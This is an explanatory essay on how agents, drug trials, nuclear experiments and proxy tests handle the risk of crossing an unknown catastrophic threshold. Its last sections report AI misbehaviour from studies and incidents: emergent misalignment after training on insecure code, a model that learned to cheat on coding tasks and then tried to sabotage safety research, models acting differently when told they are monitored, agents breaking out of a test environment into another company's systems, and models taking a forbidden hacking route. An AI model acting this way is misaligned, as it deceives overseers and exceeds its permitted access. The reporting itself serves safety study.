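Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that it is ruinous for an agent to aim only to do as well as possible in the end, whatever happens on the way. They studied *asymptotically optimal* agents, which eventually act as well as any agent could from their current position, in any environment that a computer program could describe. Earlier mistakes do not count, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a crater meets this standard because no policy could do better from there.

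To meet this standard everywhere, the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button 100 times without benefit and decides never to press it again. Its observations don't rule out an environment in which the 101st press brings maximum reward forever, and in that environment the agent would fall short of the optimum by giving up. The same argument applies after any number of presses. But if every press carries at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 presses is below 1%, and its chance of surviving if it keeps pressing forever is zero.

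The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way of earning near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Under that assumption, with probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it has lost so many options that it couldn't destroy itself even if it tried.

They conclude that designers should give up this kind of optimality. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never finding out. A Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to the possible environments, can be similarly sensible. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing now but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. The agent tries the second action early on. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing,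 it estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever give a reward and stops trying it. It may miss a large reward, just as an experimenter who stops at 30 may miss a threshold at 90.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about a trap without entering it if someone else already knows where it is. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it hands control to a mentor and watches. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. However, it relies on an idealised calculation over every environment that a program could describe.

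Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) looked for a more practical method in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They first showed that, in general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

Suppose an agent faces 100,000 kinds of situation equally often. In each, one action is safe and the other has a 1 in 400,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and knowing the safe action in one kind reveals nothing about the others. The agent makes 10 million decisions and may ask which action is safe 10,000 times. It must guess in at least 90,000 kinds of situation and guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes the risky action about 4.5 million times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

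The agent can do much better if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. If the agent follows advice the mentor gave in a situation at distance x from the current one, the extra risk of catastrophe is at most L × x, for some constant L. This constant plays the same role as the maximum rate of change in the reactor example, although the agent doesn't need to know its value.

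Their algorithm, in the 2025 version, works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, designed for problems without catastrophes, proposes an action.
2. The agent checks whether the mentor has already chosen that action in a situation within a distance ε of this one.
3. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and remembers the answer.
4. The agent also asks at random from time to time, so that the ordinary algorithm keeps improving.

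Suppose a system with a doctor as its mentor decides from size alone which spots on X-rays need a biopsy. Let L be 0.01 per millimetre and ε be 0.1 millimetres. If the doctor has ordered a biopsy for a 3 mm spot, the system may order one for a 3.05 mm spot without asking, but it has to ask about a 4 mm spot. If the doctor would have decided differently about the 3.05 mm spot, the mistake adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Ten mistakes could add at most 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. Reducing ε to 0.01 mm would lower that to 0.1 percentage points, but covering sizes from 0 to 10 mm would take roughly 1,000 questions per action instead of 100.

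Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can reduce both the risk and the rate of asking if it knows how long it will run and chooses ε accordingly. Over T steps, with n features describing each situation, and ignoring constant factors,

total added risk ≤ L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + s)

share of steps spent asking ≤ T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d + s + D).

Here d measures how complex the mentor's policy might be, s measures how unevenly the environment may choose situations, and D grows with the range of situations the agent meets. "Added risk" means risk beyond what the mentor would have taken in the same situations. Both bounds fall towards zero as T grows. The total risk falls, not just the risk per step, because a longer run uses a smaller ε, which reduces the danger of each mistake faster than the number of mistakes grows.

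The 2025 paper also shows that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even in an environment with traps and infinitely many states. In Heaven or Hell, the agent would ask before its first action and follow the mentor to Heaven. Earlier results of this kind covered only finitely many states, so an agent with enough time could ask the mentor about each one.

### What the mentor has to know

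The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The mentor answers before the agent acts, every time the agent asks.
- The agent can always tell how similar the current situation is to earlier ones.
- Local generalization holds.
- The agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn from if mistakes were harmless.
- The agent observes everything relevant about its situation.

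Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is a major unsolved problem in machine learning. The number of questions also grows very fast with the number of features. For the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)) to fall to 1%, the agent needs 100 million steps with one feature, a trillion with two, and 10^44 with ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

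An agent that follows a mentor in unfamiliar situations may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions that a human who only blocks obvious errors might let through. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid such a sequence simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise it as dangerous when an agent attempts it.

The agent's safety still depends on the mentor's, because the guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that if nobody can act safely in an application, it may be better to avoid it altogether. A surgeon can guide a surgical robot because surgeons have operated before, but when a stage goes further than anyone has gone, the mentor doesn't know where the threshold is either. The agent can learn the mentor's caution, including a decision not to proceed, but if the mentor goes ahead, the agent takes the same risk.

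For cases without a mentor, Plaut and colleagues suggest studying agents that learn from bad experiences they can survive. For example, someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. Their model doesn't yet include such experiences. These experiences would help only if milder harms came before the fatal one and resembled it closely enough to serve as a warning.

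## Escalation rules in drug trials and nuclear critical experiments

Doctors giving a new drug to its first human volunteers can't ask anyone who already knows what is safe, and neither can physicists assembling nuclear fuel in an untried arrangement. Both follow written rules on how far each step may go and when to stop. The rules look similar, but physicists can measure how close they are to the danger, which doctors usually can't do.

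### The first dose

Researchers have to choose a drug's first human dose using evidence from outside the human body. In one method, toxicologists find the highest dose that did no observable harm in animals, convert it to the human dose that would give the same exposure, and divide by a safety factor. In a second method, researchers estimate, partly from tests on human cells, the lowest dose that should have any biological effect in people.

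The two methods can give very different first doses. If the harmless animal dose corresponds to 20 mg in people and the safety factor is 10, the first method gives 2 mg. If tests on human cells suggest that effects begin at 0.1 mg, the second method gives 0.1 mg, which is 20 times lower. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), a first dose for healthy volunteers should normally be too low to have the effect the drug is designed for.

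### Raising the dose in cancer trials

Cancer researchers have the most formal rules for going up from there, because they expect many of their drugs to be toxic. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients, often between 20% and 33%, suffers a side effect severe enough to rule out going higher. The oldest common rule is the 3+3 design:

- Three patients take the current dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three take a higher one.
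- If one does, three more patients take the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of them has a severe side effect.
- If two or more patients at a dose have one, escalation stops, and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

Suppose three patients take 40 mg and one develops severe diarrhoea. Three more take 40 mg without trouble, so under the rule the next group gets a higher dose. One bad reaction in six patients is weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The table shows how often the rule leads to a higher dose for given true rates.

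| True chance of a severe side effect | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The 3+3 design stops only after at least two patients have had severe side effects at the same dose, unless the trial runs out of doses to try. It therefore has to exceed the maximum tolerated dose to identify it. That can be acceptable when doctors can treat the side effects and the patient may benefit from the drug, but the European Medicines Agency considers a search for the maximum tolerated dose inappropriate in healthy volunteers.

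The *continual reassessment method* uses results from every dose to choose the next one. Investigators first guess how likely each dose is to cause severe side effects, update all the estimates after each patient or group, and give the next patient the dose whose estimate is closest to a target rate. Suppose they guess rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 35% for four doses, and the target is 20%. A common version raises all four guesses to the same power and estimates that power from the results. If early side effects lower the power from 1 to 0.7, the estimates become 12%, 20%, 32% and 48%, and the next patient gets the second dose instead of the third.

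This method aims at the target and may overshoot it. *Escalation with overdose control* adds a limit, choosing the highest dose for which

P(dose is above the maximum tolerated dose, given the results so far) ≤ α,

where α is often 25%. It makes the search more cautious when the results are few, because the curve is then more uncertain.

Both methods have difficulty with side effects that appear late. If doctors must watch each patient for 12 weeks, six successive groups take more than a year. The *time-to-event* version of the continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM) lets new patients join before earlier ones finish. In its simplest form, a patient who has gone 3 of the 12 weeks without a severe side effect counts as roughly a quarter of a patient, while one who has had a severe side effect counts in full.

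Twelve patients at week 3 therefore count as about three. This is reasonable if side effects are equally likely in every week. If nearly all of them begin in the last month, those twelve patients have provided almost no evidence about the dose's safety, and the trial may already be moving to a higher one.

### How well the designs perform

Statisticians compare these designs by simulating trials in which they know the right dose. In one case from *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, the right dose was the third, which caused severe side effects in 20% of patients, compared with 4% at the dose below and 71% at the dose above. The continual reassessment method chose it in about 76% of simulated trials, and a simple rule with groups of four chose it in 79% to 80%. The 3+3 design gave about half of its patients doses that were too low.

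The calculations behind the table above imply that a basic 3+3 trial would choose correctly in about two-thirds of such cases. Even with cautious early steps, it would also try the fourth dose in nearly 70% of them, exposing at least three patients to a 71% chance of severe harm.

Adding an overdose limit can also make a design less accurate. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* found that a model with a 25% limit often stopped too early and so had a low rate of correct dose choices, especially when the first dose was the right one. The 3+3 design was also generally less accurate than the other model-based designs.

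Another family of designs, BOIN, compares the share of patients with severe side effects at the current dose with two cutoffs fixed in advance. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* reports that BOIN chooses the right dose more often than the 3+3 design. *BE-BOIN* used simulated trials to compare an extension for late side effects with a version of the continual reassessment method. The extension chose the right dose in 55% of trials and the reassessment method in 52%, and the reassessment method gave too high a dose to about four more patients per trial. But when the highest available dose was the right one, the reassessment method chose it in 87% of trials and the extension in 68%, because the reassessment method escalates more readily and there was no higher dose to give by mistake.

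No design can reliably detect a rare disaster in groups this small. If a dose kills 1% of patients, a group of six will have no deaths 94% of the time.

### TGN1412: a first step that went too far

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates immune cells. Eight healthy men took part in London on 13 March 2006. Six received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, about one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated, and two received a placebo. Staff started a new infusion every 10 minutes, and each lasted 3 to 6 minutes.

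Five of the six developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had muscle pain within 95 minutes. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006), the damage led to amputations of fingers and toes.

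Staff had already started at least five of the eight infusions by the time any headache could have appeared, and they started the last one 20 minutes after that. If they had waited two hours between volunteers and treated the first man's pain as a reason to stop, only he would have received the drug. The wait would have protected the other five but would not have made the dose safer for him.

The first step of the trial caused the harm, so making later steps smaller would not have prevented it. *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* reported that the British regulator found staff had followed the agreed protocol and given the correct dose. The regulator did not comment on whether staff should have treated one volunteer at a time.

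### BIA 10-2474: harm that built up over days

The second disaster came in January 2016 in Rennes, France, after many steps had gone well. BIA 10-2474 was meant to block FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm. Other groups then took the drug daily. One completed its course at 20 mg a day, and the next six volunteers took 50 mg a day.

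On the fifth day, one of the six participants fell ill and went to hospital. The other five took a sixth dose the next morning, before the trial stopped. The first man hospitalized died, and *Elevated Brain Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase Induces Depressive-Like Phenotypes in Rodent Models* reports that the other five also went to hospital. US regulators suspended trials of other drugs that block the same enzyme.

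Each daily dose was half the largest single dose that volunteers had tolerated, so it seemed to be within the range already tested. But over five days, each man took a total of 250 mg. Investigators who measure escalation by the single dose can miss an increase in total exposure.

They may also monitor the wrong effect. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that, after nearly 18 months, American and European regulators concluded that the drug had caused harm by acting on something other than its intended target, FAAH. Measuring how completely the drug blocked FAAH would therefore have given little warning. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH blockers without similar harm. There had been some warning signs in animals, including deaths and unsteady movement, according to *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide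 hydrolase inhibition*.

### Rules on waiting and stopping

After the London trial, the British government appointed a group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group made 22 recommendations. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports one of them, that doctors in trials of this kind should give the first dose to only one person, then wait long enough for adverse reactions to develop before treating anyone else.

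The European Medicines Agency first issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it in 2017, after the Rennes trial. The revised version took effect in February 2018. It leaves many of the numbers to the company running the trial, which has to justify them in advance. Its main rules on escalation are:

- The company sets the largest allowed increase between groups and a maximum exposure. Steps should be smaller where the response rises steeply.
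- In every group, one volunteer normally takes the drug before the others, or one takes the drug and another a placebo.
- Nobody in the next group takes the drug until staff have treated the current group and reviewed its safety data together with the data from earlier groups.
- In healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but non-serious ones in the same group.
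- The company may allow for a longer review if new data call for it, but needs formal approval to shorten one.

The guideline sets no standard waiting time. The interval depends on how the drug moves through the body, what it does there and how uncertain both are. This flexibility makes sense because drugs differ so much, but it means that people who haven't yet seen the drug act in a human must make the hardest judgement. To use the waiting-time formula for delayed harm, they need a mean delay, which they can only estimate from animals, laboratory tests and similar drugs.

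In London, waiting a few hours after dosing the first volunteer would have limited the harm to one man. In Rennes, a delay would have revealed the danger only if the first volunteer had taken daily doses for at least five days before anyone else began. Even without that delay, the stopping rule could have spared the other five their last dose if staff had recognised the first man's illness quickly enough as a possible reaction to the drug.

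Such disasters are unusual. Duff described clinical trials in general as having an excellent safety record, and Sideri, in a note on the revised guideline, reports that the European Medicines Agency considers serious harm in first-in-human trials very rare. But "very rare" is not a measured rate, and even if 300 people take a type of drug without serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as 1% per person.

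An average risk per volunteer also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Suppose one new drug in 1,000 injures everyone who takes the first dose, and each first group contains six people. The average risk is 0.1% per volunteer, but each harmful drug injures six people. Treating one person first doesn't change the chance that a trial injures somebody, but it limits the injuries to one person if the reaction appears before the next person takes the drug.

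### The approach to criticality

Nuclear fuel can sustain a chain reaction when each neutron that splits an atom leads, on average, to at least one more neutron that does the same. Physicists call this average k, and the fuel is critical when k reaches 1. Below that point, every chain dies out, but the chains get longer as k approaches 1. A single starting neutron produces a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k) = M

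neutrons, counting itself. M is the multiplication. It is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99.

A neutron counter therefore gives a warning long before the threshold. Since M grows without limit as the assembly nears the critical point, physicists plot 1/M, which falls to zero there. They calculate 1/M by dividing the count rate before the first addition by the current rate, as the training text *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* explains. They then draw a line through the latest two points to predict where 1/M will reach zero. A common rule limits each addition to half the predicted distance to that point.

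The table shows an idealised series in which the fuel becomes critical at 50 kg and the line is straight. The experimenters begin with 20 kg and use earlier calculations to choose a first addition of 10 kg.

| Fuel | Counts per second | 1/M | Predicted critical mass | Largest next addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 100 | 1.00 | – | 10 kg |
| 30 kg | 150 | 0.67 | 50 kg | 10 kg |
| 40 kg | 300 | 0.33 | 50 kg | 5 kg |
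| 45 kg | 600 | 0.17 | 50 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 47.5 kg | 1,200 | 0.08 | 50 kg | 1.25 kg |

The additions shrink automatically, as the steps did in the reactor example for safe Bayesian optimization. Here the experimenters don't need to know the rate of change in advance, because they can estimate it from each pair of readings. The series also meets the warning-zone condition, since the signal appears well before the threshold and each step stops short of the threshold.

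Real plots are often curved. If 1/M falls slowly at first and faster later, early predictions overestimate the critical mass. Suppose the count at 30 kg is only 125, making 1/M 0.8. The line then predicts a critical mass of 70 kg, and the rule allows another 20 kg, which would bring the fuel to its true critical mass of 50 kg. Limiting each addition to half the predicted distance keeps the fuel below critical as long as the predicted distance is less than twice the true distance.

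The physicists also have to wait, because the neutron population takes time to settle after each addition. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* puts the usual wait at one to two minutes and says it lengthens near the critical point. In the table's example, an experimenter who reads the counter too soon at 45 kg might see 450 counts instead of 600. The predicted critical mass would then be 55 kg, and the rule would allow an addition of 5 kg, again enough to reach the true critical mass. The experimenter can tell the wait is over when the count stops rising.

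Crossing the critical point by a tiny amount need not be disastrous, because a small share of neutrons appears seconds or more after the fission that produces them, which keeps the reaction growing slowly enough to control. A second threshold, prompt criticality, lies slightly further on. Beyond it, the reaction can grow without those late neutrons and may surge in a fraction of a second. In a shallow tank of uranium solution at Oak Ridge in 1956, the two thresholds were about 1 mm of depth apart.

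### Accidents with the rule absent, broken or followed

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists 38 accidents with reactors and critical experiments between 1945 and 1997. These accidents killed twelve people. Some show what the inverse-multiplication rule can and can't prevent.

In April 1952, a team at Los Alamos was stacking uranium plates by remote control. It assembled nine plates and then ten without reaching the critical point. Two people independently miscalculated, and the team went on to eleven. Regulations required a graph of the readings, which would have shown clearly that eleven plates were too many, but nobody had drawn one. The reaction surged until an automatic system separated the stack, but nobody received any radiation.

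The year before, operators at Hanford, in Washington state, had waited too briefly between steps as they withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from a plutonium solution, and the solution went past critical. Nobody was hurt, but plutonium contaminated the experimental area.

A correct reading doesn't prevent an accident if part of the assembly then slips out of place. In August 1945, a physicist at Los Alamos was stacking metal bricks by hand around a plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. His counters showed that the last brick would take the assembly past critical, so he began to withdraw it. It slipped from his hand and fell onto the core, and he died 28 days later. In May 1946, another physicist was demonstrating a similar assembly with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold up one edge of the upper shell. The shell closed, and he died nine days later. Seven other people in the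 room were exposed to radiation.

In 1963, experimenters at Livermore, California, raised the central part of a uranium assembly in steps and took seven successful measurements. After the eighth step, which also looked normal, the assembly suddenly went far past critical. About 15 kg of uranium burned and 10 kg melted. The central part had probably lifted some of the surrounding metal rings, which then dropped into place, so the assembly was no longer in the arrangement the experimenters had measured. Thick shielding kept the radiation doses very low.

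Distance and shielding often kept accidents from being fatal. In a foreword to the review, Hugh Paxton recalls that operators at Los Alamos worked a quarter of a mile from the later experiments. When one accident happened, the person at the controls exclaimed "a disaster!", but nobody was harmed.

McLaughlin and colleagues also examine 22 accidents in plants that processed nuclear material. They attribute none to faulty calculations by the safety analysts or to equipment failure alone. Human error was the dominant cause in every case. The accident rate fell from about one a year in both the United States and Russia around 1960 to about one every ten years. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last reported accident to 1999. The physics was already well understood, and plants improved by using safer vessels, written standards and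 specialist staff.

### What the two kinds of rule depend on

The nuclear rule works because a known physical law relates the reading to the distance from criticality. Experimenters can predict the critical point before they reach it and check the prediction against each new reading. If 1/M falls faster than expected, they learn while they can still stop that the critical point is nearer than they thought.

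A dose-escalation trial has nothing comparable. If three patients have no severe side effects, the true rate at that dose could still be as high as 63%, and the result doesn't show what a higher dose will do. Model-based designs extrapolate to higher doses using an assumed curve of risk against dose. That curve may be a reasonable guess for familiar side effects, but no known law predicts when a new antibody will set off the whole immune system.

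Doctors do have partial signals, such as the concentration of a drug in the blood, how strongly it acts on its target, and mild symptoms that may precede serious ones. The European Medicines Agency recommends using such measurements to guide escalation, and asks companies to consider how reliably staff can detect harm before it becomes serious or irreversible. These signals are useful when they track the process that causes the harm, which they would not have done in Rennes. In London, the headaches were a real warning, but they appeared only after each man had received his full dose.

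The agency suggests slow infusions because staff can stop one partway. A TGN1412 infusion would have had to last well over an hour for the first symptoms to appear before it ended. A physicist who sees the neutron count rising too fast can usually pull the fuel apart, but a doctor often can't remove a drug already in the body. Drug trials therefore depend more on a very low first dose and on limiting how many people receive it.

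## Safer proxy experiments and how much they reveal about the dangerous stage

The monkey study that preceded the TGN1412 trial was a misleading proxy experiment. A good result from a proxy is evidence of safety only if the proxy would probably have given a bad result if the danger had been real.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the next stage has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A proxy test raises the alarm for 80% of dangerous systems and, wrongly, for 10% of harmless ones. If the system passes, the chance of catastrophe falls to

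0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 1.2%.

The test is weaker if some dangers are missing from the small version. If half of the hazards exist only at full scale, and the test never raises the alarm for those, it catches 40% of dangerous systems and the risk after a pass is 3.4%. If the test flagged a few of the systems with those hazards by chance, the risk would fall to 3.1%. Even a test that had no false alarms and caught every hazard present at small scale would leave a risk of 2.6%.

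A dangerous system may also recognise the test and behave well until it ends. It would then set off the alarm no more often than a harmless system, so the detection rate would fall to the false-alarm rate of 10%, and a pass would leave the risk at its original 5%.

To put a value on each test, suppose running the stage brings a benefit of 10 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 400. Without a test, the stage has an expected value of 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10, so the experimenter should not run it. The table shows the results for an experimenter who runs the stage only after a pass.

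| Dangerous systems the test catches | Risk left after a pass | Expected value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 4.65 |
| 40% | 3.4% | −3.15 |
| 10% | 5% | −9 |

An experimenter who knows that the test catches only 40% will decline to run the dangerous stage even after a pass, for a payoff of zero, so the test does no harm. One who wrongly believes it catches 80% will go ahead after a pass, expecting to gain 4.65, but will lose 3.15 on average. A proxy can therefore be worse than no proxy if it leads someone to run a stage they would otherwise have refused.

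### Calculation in place of a trial

Sometimes the only proxy is a calculation. In the early 1940s, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the heat released would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody could test this on a small scale, because only a bomb could produce such temperatures. Teller's colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, never believed in the danger.

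Emil Konopinski, Teller and others calculated whether a hot region of air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. They deliberately overestimated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their 1946 write-up, which gives the smallest ratio of losses to gains as about 1.6 and calls this "disquieting". That ratio applied only at a temperature that no bomb then planned could reach.

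The first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets hours beforehand on whether it would destroy the world. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found nothing in the 1946 analysis by Konopinski and his co-authors that would yield such a number. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had invented it and that it was far too large. Kent considers the case against atmospheric ignition convincing, but notes that Konopinski and his co-authors themselves wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

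Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a calculation can't make a risk as small as the number at the end of it. That number assumes that the argument is sound. The full risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so a more precise calculation within the same argument would barely change the total.

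Serious flaws in scientific papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals' papers do. The error may lie in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. The Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, knew the theory well and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

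Particle colliders later raised the same problem. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the analysis treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be alive to observe it if they had been destroyed. Their corrected calculation still gave a very low risk.

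A flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but if the estimate is one in a billion, correcting the flaw could raise it far more than it could lower it. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, since there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world and dropping it therefore looks no more dangerous than holding on to it.

Independent arguments reduce the risk that a safety case is wrong. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing and share no assumptions, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The 2008 safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN had this structure. Physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that black holes stable enough to survive would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that neutral, stable ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed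 stars that astronomers can still see. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even a one in a trillion chance that the arguments are wrong in a way that matters would be so much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ that the smaller figure adds nothing.

Someone also has to decide how low a risk is low enough. Kent found that one group of physicists had said an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after he criticised it. He recommends that people with no stake in the experiment help decide the acceptable level of risk well before it takes place.

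### When the trial is the release

For some projects, a small test is either uninformative or impossible to keep small. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by adding sulphur to the upper atmosphere to form droplets that reflect sunlight. Robock, Bunzl and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that testing it properly would require full-scale use. A small release can show how droplets form in clean air, but not how they grow when new sulphur enters an existing cloud of droplets. This growth matters because larger droplets reflect less sunlight for the same amount of sulphur and fall sooner.

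Natural variation also hides the climate's response to a small test. Suppose the world's average temperature varies by about 0.1°C from year to year, independently each year, around a known baseline. Detecting a cooling of d degrees then takes roughly

(0.2 / d)² years.

A cooling of 0.1°C takes about 4 years to detect, one of 0.05°C takes 16, and one of 0.01°C takes 400, so halving the cooling quadruples the time needed to detect it. Robock and colleagues warned that a test large enough to give a clear answer could itself disrupt food production on a large scale.

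MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues replied in *Can We Test Geoengineering?* (2011) that a test well below full strength could still provide useful information about the climate's response if it ran long enough. Both sides accept that a smaller test takes longer or shows less. Volcanic eruptions are a natural proxy. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two, but a single burst doesn't show what happens when the injections continue. Researchers rely on computer models for that, and those models can be wrong in the ways Ord and colleagues describe.

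At least the droplets fall out of the atmosphere within a few years if the injections stop. A gene drive may be impossible to recall. It is a genetic element that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it does the animals no good. Researchers hope to use such drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. If an ideal drive starts in a fraction q of the gene copies in a population that mates at random, the fraction still without it after t generations is

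(1 − q)^(2^t).

A gene drive released at a frequency of 0.1% reaches 64% in ten generations and 98% in twelve, whereas an ordinary gene would stay at about 0.1%. The size of the release affects how soon the drive takes over, but hardly affects how common it eventually becomes.

Real drives are less effective, because some animals develop resistance. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*, modelled this resistance and found that even the weakest drives then reported would probably spread widely. Very little migration was enough to carry them into neighbouring populations. A field trial on an island could therefore become a general release if a few animals left.

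The proposed proxies for an unlimited gene drive are self-limiting designs. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) describes a drive made of several genetic elements, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first, so natural selection gradually removes it, and the others then lose their advantage one after another. A trial could show whether the genetic change works in the wild and how it affects the local ecosystem. It could reveal little about what an unlimited drive would do in distant populations, because the design keeps the drive from spreading that far. Its safety also depends on the chain staying in order. Noble and colleagues warn that a rearrangement could join the elements into a self-sustaining loop.

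### Small models that show a suspected failure

AI researchers use several kinds of proxy. One is a model too weak to do much damage, trained to show a failure they fear in stronger models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The strongest of them, GPT-4o, then gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about a fifth of the time. Other researchers soon reproduced the effect in much smaller models.

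These experiments suggest that a more capable model that learns one kind of bad behaviour in training may start to behave badly in general. The evidence from larger training runs is mixed. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training also tried to sabotage safety research in tests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported no such change of character in its o3 model over a long stretch of reinforcement learning, although the model often took forbidden actions in tests. That result doesn't refute the prediction, because successful cheating was very rare during that stretch and the suspected cause was therefore largely absent.

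Researchers can train a small model to fail in order to show that a failure is possible and to test remedies. This doesn't show how often the failure will arise by itself in a larger model. Model size may also be the wrong basis for extrapolation. A study of ten models, reported by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat in November 2026, compared how often each model followed instructions when told it might be monitored and when told it was not. The gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, with no direct link to model size. A model with about 70 billion parameters had the largest gap, ahead of a bigger model from another company. The choices were hypothetical, and the wording of the instructions affected some of the results.

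### Isolated environments and simulated deployments

Developers can also test the full-sized model in an environment where its actions should have no outside effects. This is a safe proxy only if the isolation holds. In July 2026 it failed, and OpenAI agents in a test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI then built a test of whether models would attack systems outside their assigned target. The test gave models very hard hacking problems and included an easier but forbidden route to the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attempted the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result is limited evidence about other tasks. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether the test is evidence of alignment at all.

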